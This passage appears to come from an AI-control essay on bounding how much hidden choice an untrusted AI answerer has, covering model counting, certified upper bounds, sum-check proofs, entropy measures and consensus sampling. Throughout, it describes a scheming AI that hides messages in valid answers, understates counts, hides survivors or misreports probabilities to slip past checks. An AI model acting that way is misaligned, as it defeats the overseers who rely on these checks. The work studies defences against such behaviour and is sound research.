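- For each y variable, add the clause "not s or y".

If s is true, the added clauses force every other variable to be true, which gives exactly one solution. If s is false, the x variables have to satisfy F and the y variables can take any values, which gives 2ᵗ × #F solutions. The total is

#G = 2ᵗ · #F + 1

Anyone can write down the solution to G in which every variable is true, without knowing anything about F. If F has no solutions, this is G's only solution, and k = 0. If F has at least one solution, G has at least 2ᵗ + 1, and k is greater than t. With t = 10, taking F to be "(a or b) and (c or d)" gives G 9 × 1,024 + 1 = 9,217 solutions, or 13.17 bits. Taking F to be the contradiction "a and not a" gives G one solution, which leaves no choice.

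A fast method for telling 0 bits of choice from at least t bits would therefore decide whether any given formula F has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. Making t larger does not help. Adding a million padding variables to G also adds about a million short clauses, and people holding a valid answer may still be unable to tell quickly whether the answerer had no choice or more than a million bits.

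This is a worst-case result, and people who write their own questions have no reason to build anything like G. They can also add a clause that excludes the answer they already have and run a SAT solver on the result. If the solver proves that there are no other solutions, k = 0. If it finds one, they can exclude that as well and run the solver again. For the clinic, the solver would find the seven other schedules and then prove that none are left. When each search is quick, this may be practical for thousands of answers or even a million (about 20 bits).

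### What counters can do now

Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, tested a counter called Ganak2 on 1,600 problems from an annual model counting competition that began in 2020. With an hour for each problem, Ganak2 counted the solutions of 1,121 problems, compared with 1,032 for the previous best counter. The competition is meant to identify challenging problems, so this 70% success rate is not the chance that a counter will succeed on any particular acceptance test.

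"Probabilistic exact" means that the counter returns the exact number, with a small chance of error. Ganak stores a short fingerprint of each subproblem instead of the subproblem itself, so its count can be wrong if two different subproblems share a fingerprint. Sharma et al. (2019), in *GANAK*, tested the original version, and its result matched the exact count on every benchmark.

More hardware helps, though counting is harder to divide among machines than searching is. A search can stop as soon as one machine finds a solution, but a count must wait for every machine to finish. Xu and colleagues' system lets idle processors take over work from busy ones. With 128 processor cores and 15 minutes per problem, it solved more problems from a recent competition than three earlier distributed counters, which solved 35, 104 and 108. On many of the harder problems, its speed rose almost in proportion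 to the number of cores. But in the worst case each new variable doubles the work, so doubling the cores would allow for only one more variable.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, note that SAT solvers, which find a single solution, routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, while programs that count all the solutions are still limited to much smaller problems. Their paper studies sets of decision trees, which are simple models often used in finance. They count the regions of possible input where a small change to certain features, such as a person's age, would greatly change the model's output.

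Naik and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. Of 3,194 problems, Ganak solved 721, and a simpler exact method that combines all the trees into a single diagram solved 153. Their own counter, XCount, solved 1,552, but it works only on decision trees and gives an approximate count. ApproxMC, a general approximate counter, solved 579, so some of XCount's advantage must come from using the structure of the trees.

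The best counter also depends on the type of problem. Shaw et al. (2024) compared six counters on 2,262 problems from 11 application areas, and cautioned against simply using the latest competition winner.

### What makes a question countable

Exact counting can work even when the number of acceptable answers is huge. In *Model Counting for Dependency Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2025), the median count among the solved problems in one set was 2⁹²²⁰, or 9,220 bits. If a problem divides into parts, a counter can reach such numbers by multiplying the counts for each part, as with the 100 separate clauses.

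How the parts are connected matters more. When a counter works round a ring of masts, it only has to keep track of the two masts at the ends of the stretch it has already covered. In a square grid, where each mast must differ from its neighbours in the same row and column, it has to keep track of a whole row. With three frequencies, a row of 12 masts has 3 × 2¹¹ = 6,144 valid colourings, and a row of 30 has about 1.6 billion. Storing a number for each colouring soon becomes impractical as the rows get longer, even though checking a finished grid is still easy.

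Preserving the structure of a problem when translating it into a formula can make counting easier. At the meeting that Marquis and colleagues describe, Stefan Szeider presented a method, developed with Alexis de Colnet, that converts a formula into a form that makes repeated counting fast. The method distinguishes the variables of the original problem from the auxiliary ones. It could handle colouring problems on a 12 × 12 grid, while the search built into a standard tool ran out of time at 9 × 9. It worked best when each rule involved only nearby parts of the problem. When rules spanned the whole width or height, a method that ignored the meaning of the variables did better.

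Some rules are also awkward to write as clauses. A budget, for example, is a single inequality but can take many clauses to express. *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2025) presents a counter that takes such inequalities directly as input. On projected problems based on tasks such as placing sensors and running auctions, it finished counting 1,957 problems, while the best clause-based counter finished 1,398. For tests written as computer code, *CSB* (2026) can count solutions to formulas about *bit-vectors*, the fixed-length strings of bits that processors work with. Its exact mode finished 418 of 661 problems, and its approximate mode finished 640.

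If counting is too slow, people may still be able to find out where the answerer has a choice. At the same meeting, Daniel Gnad described how a program can do this for automated planning by checking, for each action, whether some valid plans include it and others leave it out. These checks are NP questions, and Gnad reported that the method works on much larger problems than exact counting does. It could show, for example, that every acceptable plan uses the same supplier but that the delivery date varies.

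Sometimes we can derive the count mathematically, without any search, as with the ring of masts and the prime factors of a 600-digit number. A general-purpose counting program would probably fail to show that there is only one set of factors, because multiplication makes nearly all their bits depend on one another.

Exact counting is much less promising for long proofs and computer programs. If a proof checker takes a billion steps, translating its run directly into a formula would produce billions of variables, well beyond the millions SAT solvers routinely handle. Later lines of a proof also depend on earlier ones, often from many pages back, so the formula is unlikely to split into independent parts. For a 10,000-character proof, the 60,000 bits allowed by its length may be the best figure available until someone proves a smaller upper bound.

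## Estimating the count and proving an upper bound

Because k is the logarithm of N, a rough count is often good enough. If an estimate of N is right to within a factor of 1.8, k is right to within log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Even an estimate that is 1,000 times too high adds only about ten bits. Exact counting is #P-hard in general, so people who want to limit an untrusted AI's choice may accept errors of this size in exchange for a faster method.

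An estimate that is too low is still worse than one that is too high, because it means the answerer has more choice than people think.

### Halving the set until it is small enough to list

The simplest way to estimate N is to test random answers and see what fraction pass. *An Approximation Algorithm for #k-SAT* (2011) points out that sampling works well when a formula has many solutions and listing them all works well when it has few. Many acceptable sets suit neither method. A ring of 100 masts has about 10³⁰ valid colourings, far too many to list, but a random colouring has only about one chance in 4 × 10¹⁷ of being valid.

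Approximate counters get around this by adding random *parity constraints*, which shrink the set by a known factor, until they can list what is left. A parity constraint requires that an even number, or an odd number, of some subset of the formula's variables be true. To draw one at random, a program flips a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, then flips once more to choose between even and odd. Random constraints can also help exclude dangerous answers, but here the counter uses them only to estimate how many answers there are.

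The last coin flip gives every solution exactly a 50% chance of meeting the constraint. Any two solutions pass or fail independently of each other. They must differ in some variable, say x, which is true in the first and false in the second. Including x in the constraint changes the result for the first solution and has no effect on the second. The coin flip for x therefore gives the first solution a 50% chance of passing, whether or not the second passes. This independence keeps the number of solutions left after m constraints fairly close to its average, N/2ᵐ.

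Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, describe how the leading approximate counter, ApproxMC, uses these constraints:

1. Add random parity constraints until fewer than a threshold number of solutions remain. The threshold is 73 at the usual settings.
2. List the remaining solutions with a SAT solver.
3. Multiply their number by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of constraints.
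4. Repeat all this with new constraints, and report the median of the results.

One of their examples has two pigeons and five holes. Each pigeon needs at least one hole, and no hole can go to both. Each hole can belong to the first pigeon, the second or neither, which gives 3⁵ = 243 arrangements. Of these, 63 leave a pigeon without a hole, so there are 180 solutions. One constraint leaves about 90 solutions, which is above the threshold, and two leave about 45. If 46 solutions survived in a round, the estimate from that round would be 46 × 4 = 184, which is the final estimate in the example. The error is 0.03 bits.

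The guarantee has two parameters, a tolerance ε and a probability of error δ. If c is the estimate, then

Pr[ N/(1+ε) ≤ c ≤ (1+ε)N ] ≥ 1 − δ

With the usual settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, k is within 0.85 bits of the truth at least 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues prove that the estimate from a single round falls outside this range with probability at most 0.36. The median of nine rounds falls outside it only if at least five of the estimates do, which has probability at most 0.19.

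A 20% chance of error is high for a safety limit, but about 340 rounds are enough to bring it below one in a million. Reducing ε is less worthwhile. Cutting it from 0.8 to 0.04 gains only 0.8 bits, but raises the threshold from 73 solutions to about 6,900 by the formula that Tan and colleagues give. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) reports that estimates are usually much better than the guarantee, but warns against asking for a tolerance of 0.8 and then assuming 0.04.

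#### How many searches an estimate takes

Adding constraints can only remove solutions, so a counter can use binary search on m, halving the range each time, instead of trying every value. Larry Stockmeyer analyzed such methods using an *NP oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. He showed that, for fixed ε and δ, the necessary number of calls to the oracle is proportional to log n, where n is the number of variables (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Approximate Model Counting*, 2023).

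Fewer calls can't be enough, because the estimate can take about n clearly different values, from one solution up to 2ⁿ, and q yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most 2^q of them. Real SAT solvers also return a solution when they find one, which gives much more information than a "yes". Chakraborty and colleagues prove that even with this information, the number of calls must grow almost as fast as log n.

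The first version of ApproxMC, introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), used 137 rounds for δ = 0.2, while the current one uses nine. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) notes that the first version also needed a number of solver calls proportional to n, which its successor reduced to a number proportional to log n. When Tan and colleagues gave ApproxMC 5,000 seconds per problem, it estimated the count for 1,211 of 1,896 problems, and for 1,787 with two newer techniques.

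Parity constraints are hard for SAT solvers to handle because each one involves about half the variables. Shorter constraints are easier and leave the same number of solutions on average, but that number varies more from one random draw to the next. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) shows that short constraints can still give probabilistic upper and lower bounds on N, though the bounds are further apart.

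### Why proving a set small is harder

An untrusted answerer has a reason to understate N. If people believe that a question leaves five bits of choice when it leaves 5,000, they may let the answer through. The clinic's answerer, if asked how many schedules would pass, could show three valid ones and say there are no others. It can't overstate the number by showing examples, because it would have to produce valid schedules that don't exist.

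Random constraints can prove that a set is large without listing its members. If N is at most 2ˢ⁻¹, then s random constraints leave at most half a solution on average, so the chance that any solution survives is at most 1/2. If solutions survive in each of 20 independent trials, we can conclude that N is greater than 2ˢ⁻¹, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. *On Lower Bounding Minimal Model Count* (2024) describes a counter that uses this principle. The answerer can find the surviving solutions itself, since anyone can check that a string passes the test and meets the constraints.

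An upper bound depends on finding no survivors. If N were at least 2ᵐ⁺⁴, m random constraints would leave 16 or more solutions on average, and the chance of none surviving would be at most 1 in 16. Five trials without a survivor would therefore show that N is below 2ᵐ⁺⁴, again with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error. But here people can't rely on the answerer's report, because it could hide survivors. They need a proof that none exist, and such proofs can be extremely long.

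Many counting programs avoid the problem by offering weaker guarantees or none. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) notes that methods that often work well in practice may have no guarantee, or a one-sided guarantee that can be arbitrarily loose. A guaranteed lower bound does not limit an answerer's choice, because the true count could be higher.

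Tan and colleagues built a version of ApproxMC that proves its estimates. In each round, it lists the survivors it found, and a separate solver proves that no others exist. A formally verified checker then checks both the list and the proof. The guarantee holds even if the counter is malicious and can see the random bits, as long as it can't influence them. The checker confirmed 1,018 of 1,202 estimates, or 84.7%, and took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average. The work also exposed a bug in the SAT solver and a slight bias in how the counter drew its random bits.

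People should be careful about letting a malicious counter retry after its proof fails, because it could keep trying until the random bits happen to support a false count. At δ = 0.2, its chance of success within ten attempts could be as high as 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With δ at one in a million, that chance would be at most about one in 100,000.

### Upper bounds that need little computation

The easiest upper bound to get comes from the length limit. Testing random strings can lower it only slightly. If a million random strings all fail, people can be confident that fewer than about 1 in 72,000 strings pass. This lowers the bound by 16 bits, from 60,000 to 59,984 for the 10,000-character proof.

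Dropping some of the test's conditions often helps more. A looser test accepts everything the original accepts, so its count is a valid upper bound, and it may be much easier to calculate. Suppose each mast in a 12 × 12 grid gets one of three frequencies, and neighbours must differ. With no rules at all, there are 3¹⁴⁴ assignments, or 228 bits. If we keep only the rules within each row, every row has 6,144 valid assignments and the bound falls to 151 bits. If we group the rows in pairs and keep all the rules inside each pair, the first column of a pair has six valid assignments, and each later column has three for any given assignment of the column before. That makes 6 × 3¹¹ assignments per pair, and six pairs give 120 bits. The people asking use the looser test only for counting and still apply the full test to the answer.

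Another shortcut works for projected counts. *Projected Model Counting* (2021) replaces the variables of interest with a different set, chosen so that the count can't go down but may be easier to estimate. On 1,376 problems where both methods finished, the shortcut added less than one bit in over 67% of cases and more than ten bits in 11%.

#### An average is not a bound

There is also a quick formula that looks like an upper bound and isn't one. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 400 random clauses, each with three literals. A clause fails only if all three of its literals are false, which happens for one in eight settings of the variables. Any given setting therefore satisfies all 400 clauses with a probability of (7/8)⁴⁰⁰, and the average number of solutions is

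2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 8 million

which is about 23 bits. The calculation takes seconds and is exactly right as an average over all such random formulas.

The average number of solutions is much less informative about any one formula. Suppose 999 formulas have 1,000 solutions each and one has eight billion. The average is about eight million, but nearly every formula has 10 bits of choice, and the exception has 33. *On the concentration of the number of solutions of random satisfiability formulas* (2010) studies the logarithm of the count, which a few huge values affect much less. The second moment method, a standard way to check whether an average is typical, uses pairs of solutions. *Random k-SAT* explains that the method fails unless most pairs consist of unrelated solutions. When solutions come in large groups of similar ones, a few formulas can account for most of the average.

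If a formula really is random, the chance that N is more than 1,000 times the average is below 1 in 1,000, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average higher. So 33 bits would be a reasonable limit for the formula with 400 clauses.

Real acceptance tests aren't random, however. If all 400 clauses contain the same literal, making that literal true satisfies every one of them, and the other 99 variables are free. The formula then has at least 2⁹⁹ solutions, so the estimate of 23 bits is too low by at least 76. The clinic's formula shows the same problem on a small scale. Its 32 clauses consist of four with four literals, 24 with two and four with one. Treating them as random gives

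2¹⁶ × (15/16)⁴ × (3/4)²⁴ × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 3.2

or 1.7 bits, while the eight valid schedules give the answerer three.

### Asking the answerer to prove the count

The answerer may have far more computing power than the people asking, so they may want it to count the valid answers too. They can't trust the number it reports, but they can ask it for a proof. The *sum-check protocol*, for example, lets a checker with little computing power test a claimed count by asking the answerer a short series of random questions.

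The checker first turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every solution and 0 for every other setting of the variables, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "and" becomes multiplication. The formula "(a or b) and (c or d)" therefore becomes

P(a, b, c, d) = (a + b − ab)(c + d − cd)

Adding up P over all 16 settings gives the number of solutions. Suppose the answerer claims, correctly, that the total is 9. The checker asks it to add up P over all values of b, c and d, leaving a as an unknown. Summing the first bracket over b = 0 and b = 1 gives a + 1. Summing the second over c and d gives 3. The right reply is therefore

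g(a) = 3(a + 1) = 3a + 3

The checker works out g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 6 = 9, which matches the claim.

So far, the answerer could have made up a polynomial that gives the right total. To test it, the checker picks a random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 18. The answerer must now show that P adds up to 18 over b, c and d when a = 5. It replies with a polynomial in b, the checker picks another random number, and so on until every variable has a value. The checker then calculates P itself and compares the result with the value given by the answerer's last polynomial. If the numbers are 5, 2, 4 and 3, both should be (5 + 2 − 10)(4 + 3 − 12) = 15.

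Now suppose the answerer claims that there are only eight solutions. Its first polynomial must satisfy g(0) + g(1) = 8, so it can't send the true polynomial, 3a + 3. It might send 2a + 3 instead. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two meet only at a = 0. Unless the checker picks 0, the answerer must defend another false claim, and it faces the same risk in each later round. If the checker chooses from p numbers, the chance that the false count passes all four rounds is at most 4/p. With p near 2⁶¹, that is less than one in 10¹⁷.

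The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, which keeps the numbers from getting too large. The prime must be greater than the largest possible count. Otherwise, the answerer could subtract p from N without changing any remainder and pass every check. When a variable appears in several clauses, the polynomials are curves instead of straight lines and can cross more often, so p may have to be even larger.

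The answerer still has to do the counting, and in the textbook version of the protocol it must go through every setting of the variables. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using *binary decision diagrams*, compact graphs that represent formulas. Proving a count takes their program little more computation than finding it. In their experiments, the checker's running time was negligible, and the chance of accepting a false count was at most 10⁻¹⁰. The method also handles formulas that contain "there is" and "for every", so it can prove projected counts.

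Sum-check also helps when the answerer is untrusted, because its proof leaves practically no room for a hidden message. In each round, only one polynomial is correct, and the checker is almost certain to catch any other. A conventional proof leaves room for a hidden message, so people should let a program check it and never read it themselves.

#### A certificate for the upper bound alone

Meel, Chakraborty and Akshay (2023), in *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting*, study certificates that need no random questions. One of them uses *hash functions*, which here are simple rules that sort all possible answers into 2ᵐ numbered boxes. The answerer supplies m hash functions such that every acceptable answer is alone in its box under at least one of them. Each acceptable answer then has its own label, made up of the number of that function and the number of the box. There are only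 m × 2ᵐ labels, so

N ≤ m · 2ᵐ, and k ≤ m + log₂ m

To check the certificate, people use a SAT solver to search for an acceptable answer that, under every function, shares its box with another acceptable answer. If the solver proves that none exists, the bound is certain, no matter how the answerer chose the functions.

Suitable functions always exist if N is at most 2ᵐ⁻². For a set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answers, m = 1,002 is enough, and the certificate proves that k is at most 1,012. Meel and colleagues also want to prove that the estimate isn't too high. This requires a harder check, which people who only need to limit the answerer's choice can skip. However, Tan and colleagues point out that nobody has turned this method into a practical tool.

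### Checkable proofs from counting software

Exact counters can produce proofs too. If a counter records its splits, additions and multiplications as a diagram, anyone can repeat the arithmetic from the bottom up. It is harder to show that the diagram includes every solution of the formula.

*Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) shows that this check is coNP-complete in general, which makes it as hard as proving that a formula has no solutions. The check becomes easy if the counter labels every dead end in the diagram with a clause that rules it out. In "(a or b) and (c or d)", the branch where a and b are both false is a dead end, labeled with the clause "a or b". A dishonest counter can't lower the count by dropping the branch where a is true and b is false, because no clause rules that branch out.

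A different system, MICE, has proof rules that follow the steps of a typical counter. Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche (2026), in *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms*, show that MICE and labelled diagrams are equivalent after moderate changes, and that both closely match what today's best counters do. A third format, CPOG, can express any MICE proof, and for some formulas its proofs are exponentially shorter.

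*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) shows that a malicious counter could fool an earlier checker into accepting a count that was too low. Over three variables, the formula "x or z" has six solutions, and adding the clause "y or not z" leaves four. The checker allowed the addition because it only made sure that new clauses never removed *all* the solutions. The lower count understates the choice by only 0.58 bits, but a formula with 100 copies of "x or z", each with its own variables, could hide 58 bits. Bryant and colleagues supplied a fix. They also wrote a checker for their own format, CPOG, and proved it correct in Lean.

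Formally verifying the checker was worthwhile in tests of *count-catcher*, which turns CPOG proofs into Lean theorems. A fast, unverified checker gave the wrong count for 7 of 91 proofs because it handled fractions incorrectly, while the verified checker got all 91 right.

These proofs can take a lot of time and storage. *count-catcher* proved the counts of 96 out of 180 competition formulas, and nearly all the failures happened while other programs were counting or writing the proof. In a typical successful case, counting took 3.5 seconds, writing the proof took 30 seconds and checking it in Lean took 16 seconds. The largest proof it checked for these formulas was 33.9 GB.

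The same tool proved that there are about 1.09 × 10²⁰ Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. A timetable that sends eight teams to eight venues over eight weeks can have this structure, and an answerer asked for one would have 66.6 bits of choice. The proof took 737 separate counts, almost eight terabytes of proofs and 90 hours of checking. It also took 983 lines of Lean to define the formula and show that its solutions correspond to Latin squares, because the counts alone only establish how many solutions the formula has.

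An upper bound requires only the part of such a proof that shows the diagram includes every solution of the formula. The diagram may also include some settings that aren't solutions. Unfortunately, the required part is the slower one to check, and it took 77% of *count-catcher*'s checking time in a typical case.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on who can do the counting.

| Situation | Method | Value to use for k |
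|---|---|---|
| The length limit is already low enough | Length cap | Bits in the longest allowed answer, plus one if shorter answers are allowed |
| A trusted counter can finish | Exact count | log₂ N |
| Exact counting is too slow, but a trusted approximate counter can finish | Estimate, with δ set very low | log₂ of the estimate, plus 0.85 if ε = 0.8 |
| Only the answerer or other untrusted software can do the counting | Proved upper bound | log₂ of the proved bound |

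The length cap is a sensible place to start because it takes no work. If the bound it gives is too high, people can drop conditions from the test until a trusted counter can count the answers that pass, and see whether that bound is low enough. If that is still too high, the next step is an estimate, which is usually much tighter than a bound from a loosened test.

If the answerer has to do the counting, people should choose the form of proof before they ask and accept only a number that passes the check. If it offers a number without a proof, they should ignore the number and use the best bound they can establish themselves, even if that is only the length cap.

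## Using entropy when acceptable answers are not equally likely

Exact counts, estimates and proved bounds all weight every acceptable answer equally, but an answerer with no hidden purpose would give some answers far more often than others. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it would usually write one that calls the standard sorting function, although a huge number of stranger programs would pass the same test. When most acceptable answers are this rare, entropy measures from information theory give smaller numbers than log₂ N, but those numbers limit an untrusted answerer's choice only under special conditions.

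### Three measures of one set

The *baseline distribution* gives each answer the probability it would have if nobody chose answers for a hidden purpose. Suppose a question has 1,025 acceptable answers. Under the baseline, one of them comes up half the time and the other 1,024 share the remaining half equally, so each has a probability of 1/2,048. Three common measures give very different results:

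| Measure | Calculation | Bits | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-count | log₂ 1,025 | 10.0 | How much choice could any answerer have? |
| Shannon entropy | ½ × 1 + ½ × 11 | 6.0 | How uncertain is the baseline answer, on average? |
| Min-entropy | −log₂ ½ | 1.0 | How easily could someone guess the baseline answer in one try? |

The log-count is k. The Shannon entropy is an average in which the common answer counts as 1 bit and each rare one as 11. It comes to about six bits, which is how many bits per answer someone would need to record a long series of baseline answers as compactly as possible. *Min-entropy* depends only on the most likely answer, and a min-entropy of one bit means that the best guess is right half the time. Min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy, and both equal the log-count when all answers are equally likely.

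Parts of an answer can be unequally likely even when the full answers are equally likely. If the clinic picks one of its eight schedules at random, Ben works on Thursday in four of them, and Chen and Dora each work that night in two. The name on Thursday's shift then has a Shannon entropy of 1.5 bits and a min-entropy of 1 bit. But an answerer that chooses the schedule can put any of the three on duty that night, so it has 1.58 bits of choice over who works that shift.

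Shannon entropy can also mislead people about how much of a secret a program reveals. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example from Smith in which two programs process a random 64-bit secret. The first program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the first nine bits. On average, the first reveals 8.17 bits and the second reveals 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first gives away the entire secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the rest. The log-count correctly ranks the first program as worse, because it has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs, or about 61 bits, while the second has 512, or 9 bits.

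### Habits are not limits

The figure of 6.0 bits describes what an honest answerer tends to do. A dishonest one could give the same rare answer every time, even one that the baseline would produce only once in 2,048 tries. That answer would pass the acceptance test each time because it is valid.

Measuring the dishonest answerer's own entropy would not help, because if it always gives the same reply, its entropy is zero even though it picked the answer it wanted out of 1,025. A single rare reply is not evidence of a hidden purpose either, since half of all honest replies are rare.

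The same problem arises with ordinary software. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) considers a program that compares a guess with a 64-bit password and replies "yes" or "no". If the password is random, the reply is almost certain to be "no", and the paper puts the average leak at about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. If the two replies are equally likely, the same program leaks one bit, the most that two possible replies can reveal.

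Security researchers therefore often calculate a program's *capacity*, the most it could leak under any probabilities for the secret's possible values. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues explain in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that a program with a small capacity leaks little whatever those probabilities are. This guarantee suits an untrusted answerer, which may know things its readers don't and can decide how often to give each answer.

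Some language models vary their answers very little. In a test described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered 20 opinion-survey questions, each in the role of five different people, and repeated each of these 100 combinations 50 times. In 57 combinations it gave the same answer every time, and the average entropy was 9% of the maximum. Judged by these answers, the model had almost no choice, although the survey offered several answers to each question. In another test, the instructions gave probabilities for two options, and swapping those probabilities moved the model's usual answer from one option to the other. A model can therefore be highly predictable under one set of instructions and still give a different answer when they change.

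Training can also change how likely a model is to give each acceptable answer without changing the acceptance test. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) trained two sizes of a language model on mathematics problems, using a program that checks only the final answer, and compared the variety of correct solution strategies before and after training. It measured variety as the *effective number* of strategies, which is the number of equally likely strategies that would have the same entropy. By this measure, the 1,025 answers above amount to only 2⁶ = 64 effective answers.

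Across six training methods, the models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their effective number of strategies, so the largest drop was about a quarter of a bit. One method also pushed the model's word-by-word entropy close to zero early in training, but the trained models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a standard test. The checking program accepted the same solutions throughout, so N never changed, and a model trained into narrow habits could still submit any other valid solution.

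### What a correct answer can reveal

Even an honest answer can carry information that nobody asked for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to return the position of any one of 4m marked entries in a long array. The array has two equal halves, labelled 0 and 1. The half whose label matches a hidden bit contains 3m of the marked entries, and the other half contains m.

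The search program checks random positions until it finds a marked entry and returns that position, so its answer is always correct. It takes the same number of steps on average whatever the hidden bit is, because the total number of marked entries doesn't change. But three-quarters of the marked entries are in the half whose label matches the hidden bit, so the returned position falls in that half with probability 3/4.

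Suppose both values of the bit are equally likely, so that a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. After seeing which half the position is in, the reader can guess the hidden bit with 75% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is

¾ × log₂(4/3) + ¼ × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

so the answer has revealed about 0.19 bits.

With 4m acceptable answers, the log-count k is much larger, at 2 bits if m = 1 and 10 bits if m = 256. The 0.19 bits is the same for any m because it measures only how much one particular search procedure reveals about one particular secret. Other procedures could reveal more. Both halves always contain a marked entry, so an answerer that knows the hidden bit could deliberately reveal all of it and still return a correct position. With 10 bits of choice, it could also serve purposes unrelated to the hidden bit.

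Holland and colleagues use the example to support a broader point about AI debate, in which AIs argue before a judge with far less computing power. A debater can slant its claims slightly with little effect on its chance of winning, and the information this reveals can build up over many rounds.

### When closeness to a baseline is enforced

Issa and colleagues propose a measure, *maximal leakage*, that shows when a number smaller than log₂ N is justified. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output can multiply an observer's chance of guessing anything about a secret. If the maximal leakage is three bits, no guess becomes more than eight times as likely to be right. They prove that the measure stays the same if the observer gets several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or decides what to guess after seeing the output.

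To calculate maximal leakage, we find the highest probability that any value of the secret could give each possible output, add up these probabilities, and take the logarithm. An answerer with a free choice can give any of the N acceptable answers with probability 1, so the sum is N and the maximal leakage is log₂ N. The leakage can be lower only if something prevents the answerer from being certain to give whichever answer it chooses.

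In the simplest case, a trusted program draws the answer from the baseline distribution, and the answerer has no choice. A weaker rule would allow each answer to be at most R times as likely as it is under the baseline. The probabilities in the calculation then add up to at most R, because the baseline probabilities add up to 1. The maximal leakage is therefore at most log₂ R, however many acceptable answers there are.

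In the earlier example of 1,025 answers, if R = 4, the answerer can give any particular rare answer with a probability of at most 4/2,048, or 1 in 512, so it can no longer give the same one every time. The limit on leakage falls from 10.0 bits to 2.

No acceptance test based on the answer alone can enforce such a rule, because the probability of an answer can't be determined from the answer itself. Someone has to control, or at least observe, how the answerer produces the answer.

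### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a way to enforce closeness to a trusted baseline when people have several AI models and don't know which of them are safe. They need only assume that at least some number of the models, *s*, are safe. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it produce an answer.
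2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all of them, and accept the answer with a probability equal to the result.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, stop and give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe and each would give a particular answer one time in a thousand, while the third model always gives it. The two lowest probabilities average 0.001 and all three average 0.334, so the procedure accepts this answer 0.001/0.334, or 0.3%, of the time that it comes up. If all three models give an answer the same probability, the procedure always accepts it.

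The second step is possible because language models calculate a probability for each successive piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Trusted software has to do this calculation, because if the third model could falsely report a probability of 0.001 for its favourite answer, all three numbers would match and the answer would pass.

#### Why the untrusted models have little influence

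In each round, the chance that a given answer comes up is the average of all the models' probabilities for it. The chance that the procedure then accepts it is the average of the s lowest of those probabilities divided by the average of all of them. Multiplying the two cancels the average of all the probabilities, so the chance of returning the answer in that round is the average of its s lowest probabilities. In the example, this is 0.334 × 0.003, or about 0.001.

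The s lowest probabilities can't average more than the probabilities from any s safe models. Over R rounds, the procedure is therefore at most R times as likely to return a given answer as a safe model picked at random. The same is true of any group of answers:

Pr[the answer is in U] ≤ R × (average probability of U among the s safest models)

Kalai and colleagues call this property *R-robustness*. U can be any set of harmful answers, and nobody has to specify it in advance. If the safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, the procedure with R = 4 has at most a four-in-a-million chance of giving one.

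R-robustness also means that the untrusted models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information. One of the proofs uses an imaginary procedure in which the safe models write R answers in advance, without any influence from the untrusted models. The untrusted models then affect only which of these answers the reader gets, if any. Kalai and colleagues show that, with suitable acceptance probabilities, this procedure returns every answer exactly as often as the real one. The untrusted models therefore have at most R + 1 options between them.

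With R = 4, the limit is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. It is the same for a single word as for a 10,000-character proof, which could otherwise leave the AI up to 60,000 bits of choice. Consensus sampling replaces a huge set of acceptable answers with a short list of answers that trusted models could have written. The limit applies to each question, so the total rises as people ask more questions.

The 2.3 bits also exclude any information that the safe models themselves reveal. In the search example, two safe models that search at random would still reveal 0.19 bits about the hidden bit. If all the models share a flaw, comparing them won't remove it.

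#### The cost in missing answers

The procedure returns nothing if every round fails. If a single round succeeds with probability Z, this happens with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ

Z depends on how much the safe models agree. The *overlap* between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that if two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 whatever the third model does. The chance of getting no answer is then at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 66% for R = 4. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on leakage to log₂ 45, or 5.5 bits.

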